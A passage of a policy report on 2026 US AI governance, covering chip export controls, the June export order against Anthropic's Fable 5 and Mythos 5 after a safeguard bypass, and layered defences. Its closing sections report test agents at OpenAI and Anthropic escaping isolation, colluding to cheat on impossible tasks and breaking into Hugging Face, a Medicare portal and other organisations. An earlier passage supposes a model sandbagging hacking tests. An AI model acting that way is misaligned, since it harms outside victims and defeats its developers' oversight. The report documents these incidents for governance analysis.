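The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the chip. If a data centre starts using a chip for a restricted purpose, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chip stays in the same rack and belongs to the same owner. The rule applies to whoever has the chip, including an operator that had no part in importing it. This interpretation has some basis, because the EAR already defined an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

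The main reason for doubt is that BIS had seemed to think it needed a new law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed but would let BIS control access to chips through cloud services. Members of Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. A court might infer from this that BIS lacked the power all along, although legislators also pass laws to settle uncertain points.

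A challenge would be difficult to bring because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions, which leaves companies fewer grounds than they would have against most regulators. Companies that need other licences from BIS also have a reason to avoid suing it.

The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now says that this always included cases in which such a company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable. That seems fair, because a company that had read the older guidance on cloud services could reasonably have concluded that renting was allowed.

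Nvidia seems to have prepared for this reading. Earlier in November, it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

### Smuggling and approved sales

Some chips reach China without a licence. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments announced that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The departments also said fines in export control cases had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, which may reflect more vigorous enforcement or just a few very large settlements.

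Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They also noted that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

The largest known case is still unresolved. Johnson writes that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials that June. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but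 the two departments announced no charges in their November 2026 statement.

A proper investigation takes time, and Nvidia's list may have stopped further sales well before any charges. But Nvidia replaces its leading chips every year or two, so if an inspection comes a year after the first suspicions, the buyer may already have had most of the benefit. The November rule instead leaves much of the checking to suppliers and data centres, which, like AI providers monitoring their own customers, earn money from the people they are supposed to turn away.

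Approved sales may matter more than smuggling. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. The committee said the Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to China's military. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and they may vary in power. But if they were all H200s, the total would be more than 1,100 times the threshold for rented chips.

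Members of both parties want to know why the Commerce Department approved the export of so many chips and took so long to act on rented computing power. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, agreed to give senators a sworn interview on 17 December, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*. House Democrats are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, affected his decisions, though nobody has found wrongdoing.

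A data centre called A201, due to open in Malaysia in 2027, could be an early test of the new rule. According to a *New York Times* report cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, it would hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best servers and was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald. The project would now almost certainly need a licence because of both its location and its customer.

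### How far Chinese models trail

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, and in July it found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of AI capabilities, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

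The size of the gap depends on the task. Kimi K3 led a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the National Law Review. But it trailed the leading American closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's hacking tests, which matter more for security.

These estimates do not show how much of the lag the controls caused. American companies started with a lead and had more money, so Chinese developers might have trailed by several months even with unlimited chips. But other factors may have masked the controls' effect. Chinese developers have rented chips abroad, some have obtained smuggled ones, and Anthropic accuses three of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. The lag might have been longer without these activities, or if the controls had been stricter and better enforced.

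A lag measured in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows, because models improve more in eight months when progress is faster. A shortage of chips may limit how many people a company can serve, or how many agents it can run at once, before it affects the quality of its best model, and none of the lag estimates would measure those limits.

Comparing the lag before and after the controls change would be more informative. If Chinese developers depended heavily on rented chips, the November rule should slow them in 2027, though large deliveries of H200s over the same period could hide the effect.

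### Buying time or encouraging substitutes

The argument that the controls buy time rests partly on what Chinese developers say and do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. People also smuggle chips and rent them abroad despite the expense and legal risk, which they would have little reason to do if there were enough Chinese chips of equal quality.

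A six-month delay from export controls would give hospitals and banks time to repair flaws found by the best American models before an open-weight model of similar ability appeared. If they made no repairs in that time, the controls would have helped American companies commercially but done little for safety.

The opposing argument is that the controls give China a reason to make its own advanced chips. Before 2022, a Chinese developer had little reason to choose a worse domestic chip and rewrite its software to use it. Once Washington could cut off supplies without warning, buying from Huawei became a way to protect against losing access to chips, and the income from those sales helps Huawei improve its next chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He has an interest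 in fewer controls, but the fall left space for Chinese competitors. The United States could eventually lose both its chip sales in China and its ability to limit China's access to advanced chips.

China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022, however, so the controls sped up an existing policy at most. The substitution argument depends mainly on whether Chinese factories can produce enough good chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory are meant to prevent that. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. That provision affects some friendly countries too. Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

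Frequent reversals are probably the worst policy on either view. The H20 decisions showed Chinese buyers that they could not rely on Nvidia, which gave them a reason to invest in domestic chips. The decisions then let them keep buying American chips in the meantime.

The combination of US policies in late 2026 is also odd. That year, the government approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies but made it harder for them to rent a few hundred abroad, even though the United States has little power over a chip once it is in China. A chip in a Malaysian data centre is easier to control, because the operator can cut off a customer, inspectors can visit with the Malaysian government's help, and Washington can threaten to stop future supplies. The approvals undermine any effort to slow Chinese developers, and letting them rent would be a less risky way to keep them dependent on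 American chips.

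## Export controls on the models themselves

Export law covers software and technical knowledge as well as hardware, so BIS can try to apply it to AI models. In January 2025 it wrote a control on model weights, which it never enforced. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls this the first export control to target specific AI models.

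### Weights, technical knowledge and access

A copy of the model's weights is the simplest thing for an export rule to control. If a developer sends the weights to a data centre in Germany, the recipient can run the model, much as if the developer had shipped a machine.

Export rules can also control technical knowledge. The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and an engineer can export it in an email or a conversation. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, a San Francisco company that explains a controlled process to a French engineer on a work visa is treated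 as having exported it to France. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the company could freely explain the same process to a French engineer with a green card.

A customer abroad who uses a model running on American servers receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. Most people use the leading American models this way, so if remote access counts as an export, export law affects hundreds of millions of customers. If it doesn't, the law mainly affects developers' foreign staff and the places where developers store their weights.

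### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial for countries outside a short list of allies, according to the National Law Review. BIS also claimed authority under the rule over weights that foreign companies had trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips.

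BIS was also worried about buyers inside the United States. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, BIS added a warning sign for American cloud companies: a foreign firm's US subsidiary pays to train an advanced model and then wants the weights.

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights. Licensing the export of a file that anyone can download would achieve little, and the EAR generally do not control published material. Oddly, this meant that a developer needed a licence to put its weights in one well-guarded data centre in India, but not to release the same weights to the whole world. The rule could help keep a closed model from leaking, but it could not stop a developer from spreading a dangerous ability by publishing the weights.

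On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed in the regulations for 18 more months, and the National Law Review warned in July 2026 that BIS could bring the rule back without notice. Holland & Knight report that the chip rule of November 2026 deleted ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad.

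The control on model weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but Commerce did not rely on it. It would have done little to restrict ordinary customers, because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when people used its models.

### June 2026, day by day

Anthropic let the government examine the new models before their release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and that nobody objected. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, another person close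 to the company said that the government had approved the release.

By then some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

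On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying system. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials on Thursday 11 June that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, first mentioned this on a call with the White House about something else, and the officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

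At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It took effect immediately, though some later summaries wrongly attach the 90-minute deadline to it. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including the company's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

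Anthropic already tried to block users in China and other restricted countries, but it had no reliable way to tell whether a user in Chicago was American or Canadian. It could comply with the order only by shutting off both models for everyone, which it did by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. Anthropic's engineers went to Washington, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 18 June, House members from both parties questioned the legal basis for a worldwide licence requirement in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued the government on 23 June.

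On Friday 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

**Tuesday 30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

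### Two accounts of the Friday

The administration blames Anthropic for the order. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly after he refused. An official told Axios that the government had spoken with Anthropic for hours early on Friday without persuading it to pull Fable 5.

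In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also said Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything. It says officials mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and later offered only verbal evidence. The company then looked at the report it believed had caused the alarm and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything Fable 5 had done in it. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with its contents.

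The two versions conflict less about the refusal than they seem to. Anthropic evidently declined to withdraw the model when officials asked, but it could still have been willing to repair a safeguard. The versions conflict more about timing, because Anthropic would have had fair warning if the discussions took hours on Friday morning, but not if the first call came at 1 p.m.

Anthropic has published more evidence on the size of the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) names the models that matched Fable 5's results, some of them much weaker, so others can check the claim. It also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion accurately, that opinion is awkward for the government. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of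 the risks and not on a phone call, and he named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

One official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because no other company's model was as dangerous as Mythos. This explanation fits the concern about military intelligence in Lutnick's letter, because someone who fully unlocked Fable 5 would have had Mythos. It also means that the government was reacting to what a worse bypass might release, and not only to what the reported one had released.

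### What came back, and on what terms

Reports of the outage's length range from two weeks, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), to three weeks, in the National Law Review. According to Anthropic's dates, the licence requirement lasted 18 days and the public was without Fable 5 for between 18 and 19 days.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
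| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreigners; Anthropic shuts it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide, in stages | Back for approved American organisations |

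Sources also disagree about whether the government lifted the order completely. It lifted the licence requirement for both models, but Mythos 5 came back only to a set of American organisations. After 30 June this limit on access no longer came from a legal order. Anthropic had never meant to sell Mythos 5 to the public, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government about access for its other partners, at home and abroad.

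Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his last letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for judging either condition and provided no right to a hearing.

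Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement, promising the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff help during tests, and computing power for joint research. The company had also trained a new filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time but blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would measure how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's defence in June depended almost entirely on the first measure. Officials never said publicly which of these had worried them, so an agreed scale might at least have clarified what the argument was about.

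### Testing the two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two powers. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The Act's wording partly supports the department, because it mentions informing a particular company as one way to impose an interim control. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review preceded the letter and that none was necessary. The department could argue that its 2018 public consultation on a list of possible emerging technologies was enough, but that list covered AI in general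 terms and predated the two products, so it would be a weak basis for controlling them.

The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, think the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but they find no precedent for applying the section to all foreigners.

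The government could reply that a ban on users in China alone would not have kept out Chinese intelligence services, because diversion always goes through intermediaries. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. This is a fair reason to treat foreign accounts with suspicion, but a poor reason to lock out Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whose identities the company knows and whose help it may have needed for the repair.

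### Whether answering a query exports anything

Neither power applies unless giving someone access to a model counts as an export or a transfer. BIS's older guidance on computing services and its rules on deemed exports suggest that it does not. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that a foreigner's potential access to technology does not count as a release if it does not reveal the technology. Asking Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet, for example, does not reveal how Anthropic built the model.

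The best counterargument is distillation, since a rival that trains a copy on a model's answers gets part of the technology. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the EAR exclude that version from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be much easier. But the order barred foreigners from asking even one question, and no one can distil a model from a single answer.

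Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a more promising theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a hacking tool that BIS controls, the instructions may be "information necessary" to develop that tool, and they do cross the border. This would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all answers, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

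Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's authority was at least "plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The published text applies the requirement to the models themselves and does not mention particular answers, so it omits the legal theory that would have best supported the government. The order's legal basis was probably stronger for employees who handle the weights, and weakest for the millions of people who only asked questions.

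### What an unpublished order does to review

The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode ever appeared in the Federal Register. Anyone affected by an ordinary regulation can read it, and usually comment on it beforehand, but Anthropic's customers and competitors could not read the letter until journalists obtained it. Other developers still do not know what kind of flaw would prompt a similar letter to them.

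Few officials have to agree to an is-informed letter. The departments of State, Defense and Energy help review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that these letters do not necessarily go through that process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the hearing, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

BIS can be challenged in court on only a few grounds, such as exceeding the powers Congress gave it or violating the Constitution. Anthropic had little reason to sue, because negotiation brought its models back in 18 days, while a lawsuit might have taken months and annoyed the officials who had to approve the models' return.

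The lawsuit came instead from Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. In The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion describes the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". A week later the government lifted the order, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for. Courts often dismiss a case at that point. They make an exception for conduct likely to recur, and Lutnick's threat to reimpose the requirement would help Legion argue that the exception applies. Without it, the government could use the same legal theory repeatedly and withdraw each order before a judge ruled on it.

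### The powers left after ECCN 4E091

The November rule removed a control that BIS was not using but left in place the powers BIS had used in June. BIS can still send an is-informed letter on either of the same grounds. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that BIS could also publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified. Every developer would then at least know which models the government was worried about.

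BIS lost its standing control on closed weights. A developer can now copy a frontier model to a data centre in an allied country without the licence that 4E091 would have required, unless another rule applies or BIS writes to the developer to require one. BIS could extend the reasoning behind its new chip controls to weights stored abroad by arguing that using them to serve a new customer is a transfer that needs a licence. It has not done so, and the argument would not work for weights kept in the United States.

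### OpenAI's release and the allies' complaints

On 26 June, the day some organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step". According to the National Law Review, OpenAI reportedly let officials approve certain customers. Axios reports that OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable but went along with this one, although no published order required it to.

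At the G7 summit in France that month, President Emmanuel Macron warned that it would hurt American AI companies, as well as the economies that relied on them, if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Trump, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were in the room. The think tank CEPA argues that the order angered Europeans and hurt the people defending networks against attack, while Chinese competitors gained ground.

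The allies have few alternatives to American models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to the National Law Review, and France's Mistral is the only company elsewhere that experts regularly describe as close to the frontier. A European bank that fears another shutdown can keep a second American supplier, but the US government could order that one shut off too. Such an order could not shut off a Chinese open-weight model running on the bank's own computers. If export controls push allied companies towards those models, American providers' monitoring and usage policies will not cover their use.

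### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order against Anthropic had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk a quarrel with the White House. Like HSF Kramer, Spencer Fane doubts that the government's testing framework is really voluntary, and argues that private directives backed by criminal penalties make it coercive in practice.

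Kessler came close to confirming this. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order.

The threat is a crude incentive, though, because Anthropic had taken part. It gave officials a preview, told them the release date and, by its own account, heard no objection. A developer could reasonably conclude that a review offers little protection if officials change their minds after the release. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to take part if a completed review gave them some assurance. For example, officials could agree not to restrict a model over a weakness they already knew about without first giving the company a set period to fix it.

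### The argument from speed

The government's defenders can reply that nothing else was fast enough. A new regulation takes months even when an agency skips public comment, and no federal law lets an official recall a dangerous AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the Commerce Department may have no option but one-off private directives unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the president's sanctions powers an even worse fit, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

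If officials sincerely believed that a hostile intelligence service might soon unlock Mythos, they had good reason to act on Friday night. That belief is a much weaker reason for keeping the order secret, or for leaving it in place for 18 days without explaining the danger. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available, but a fast instrument can also be made answerable. Congress could allow an emergency order that lapsed after, say, ten days unless officials published their reasons and a judge agreed to extend it. Anthropic itself said in its statement on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

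Export law's other weakness is that it sorts people by nationality, and acting quickly does not fix that. A faulty safeguard is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The June order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. If the citizenship data it may now collect lets it do so next time, the same order would cut off allied hospitals and banks but leave the model available to every American, including any who had learned to get around its safeguards.

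## How the layers combine, and what passes through all of them

Four layers are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they fail separately or together.

### The arithmetic of several barriers

Suppose each of the four layers misses 20% of dangerous cases. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often any layer fails. If the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of the cases, or one in 625, pass all four.

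Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a single cause that defeats all four layers at once. That cause lets through 2% of cases (a tenth of 20%). Each layer still misses another 18% for unrelated reasons, and all four miss together in 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%, of cases. The total is about 2.1%, roughly thirteen times as many as before.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. They developed it in the 1970s for nuclear power plants, where a flood or a maintenance error could disable several backup pumps together. If one component fails with probability Q, and a fraction β of its failures come from a cause that all the components share, the probability that all n components fail is roughly:

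βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

In the example, Q is 0.2, β is 0.1 and n is 4. A layer that does not apply to a threat misses every case, so it counts as 1 in the multiplication and n falls by one.

| Layers that apply | Passes all, if failures are independent | Passes all, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

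Adding a fifth layer barely changes the last column, because the new layer shares the same weakness. Halving β to 5% does much more, reducing the figure for four layers to about 1.1%. With numbers like these, a government would gain more from making its existing layers independent than from adding another.

The model is crude. A real shared cause may defeat two layers and leave the others working. Attackers also look for whatever gets through and try again, so their attempts are not a random sample. Chip controls can only make some dangerous models rarer or delay their arrival, whereas a filter catches or misses individual attacks.

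### What the layers have in common

The most obvious shared cause is access. Government testers see the models that a developer offers them. A developer that does not realise a research model is dangerous has little reason to submit it, and if it doesn't, the testers will miss the danger too.

Companies and governments also use similar tests. A model that recognised a hacking test and deliberately did badly on it could fool both the company's safety committee and the government's evaluators. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) describes further links between the companies themselves, which use overlapping training data, cloud providers and software for running agents, and hire each other's staff. A jailbreak discovered at one company may therefore work at others before any company has finished its own review.

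A political dispute can have a similar effect on officials. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War led to the Commerce Department's order against its models in June. But officials who already distrust or like a company may all interpret ambiguous evidence to fit that view, so three agencies' opinions may be less informative than three independent ones.

### A criminal who uses a hosted model

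Suppose somebody opens an account with an American provider and asks its model to help break into a company's network. Chip controls do not affect this, because the provider already has the chips. The other three layers can apply. The developer's safety framework should have led it to measure the model's hacking ability and add safeguards, government testers may have found weaknesses in those safeguards, and the provider monitors the account under its usage policy.

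These three are not fully separate, because the same company set the threshold, built the filters, gave the model to the testers and runs the monitoring. If its staff have not thought of a kind of attack, the filters and monitoring will probably both miss it. Government testing is most useful here when the testers try attacks the company did not think of.

The provider and the victim are the parties most likely to notice an attack that uses a model. The victim may see an intruder without knowing that a model was involved, and the provider may not know whether the suspicious requests it sees led to a successful attack. Anthropic, the provider in the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, noticed the campaign only after some break-ins had succeeded.

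Even so, the layers handle this case best. Somebody is watching during the attack and can cut the attacker off within minutes. The main weakness is that the attacker can then switch to a model that nobody can cut them off from.

### An open-weight model released abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model about as good at hacking as the best American models were six months earlier. American safety frameworks do not apply to the developer. No American or British official can insist on testing the model before its release, and a user who runs it at home has no provider. Chip controls may have delayed or weakened the model, but they do not affect copies already downloaded.

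*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. The worm changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One good reason to agree is that OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them, but no company could switch off the models behind a real worm of this kind.

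Some people, though, use open-weight models through a host. The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The hosts serving those customers could filter requests and close accounts, as OpenAI does. But a host did not train the model and may know little about its dangers, and a criminal can choose a less strict host or buy hardware to run the model. Modified copies are also hard to track. According to the National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

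Government testers can detect the danger by testing the published weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and, together with UK AISI, with Kimi K3. By then, only network defenders can do much about it. The Chinese government could have stopped the release, but foreign governments cannot count on it to do so.

Congress is considering a narrower measure. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would ban Chinese open-weight models from federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This could protect agencies from faults in the models they use, but it would not protect them from attackers who use the same models against them.

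### Agents that got out of their developers' tests

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. Such break-ins, which have happened several times, are the hardest case for the layers of governance to handle.

The largest incident began in OpenAI's research systems in May. OpenAI had meant to isolate many of its agents from one another and from the internet, but some got around both limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw signs of this in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They fixed the immediate security problems and allowed hacking tests to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI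 missed or failed to act on.

On 8 July, agents taking one of these tests began communicating again. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they started looking for ways to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and spread through its systems over the next two days. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, separately from the pilot review the two organisations published in October. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

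Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it first disclosed its role. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Its staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, nine days after the break-in and 55 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission.

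OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found that three of its models had broken into three organisations, with the first break-in in April. Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up, which left the test machines connected to the internet although the models had been told they were not. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real company data. Another published software online that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

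The newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real, while the oldest made the same identification and continued. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June local time. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no patient records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found the incident in a review of old test records and had documented it by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company told the agency concerned, Services Australia,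 on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Break-in | 11 July | Earliest in April | 18 June, US time |
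| Who detected it | Hugging Face | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Developer knew of its role | 20 July | 23–24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer began telling those affected | By 21 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of developer's role | 21 July | 30 July | Late September |

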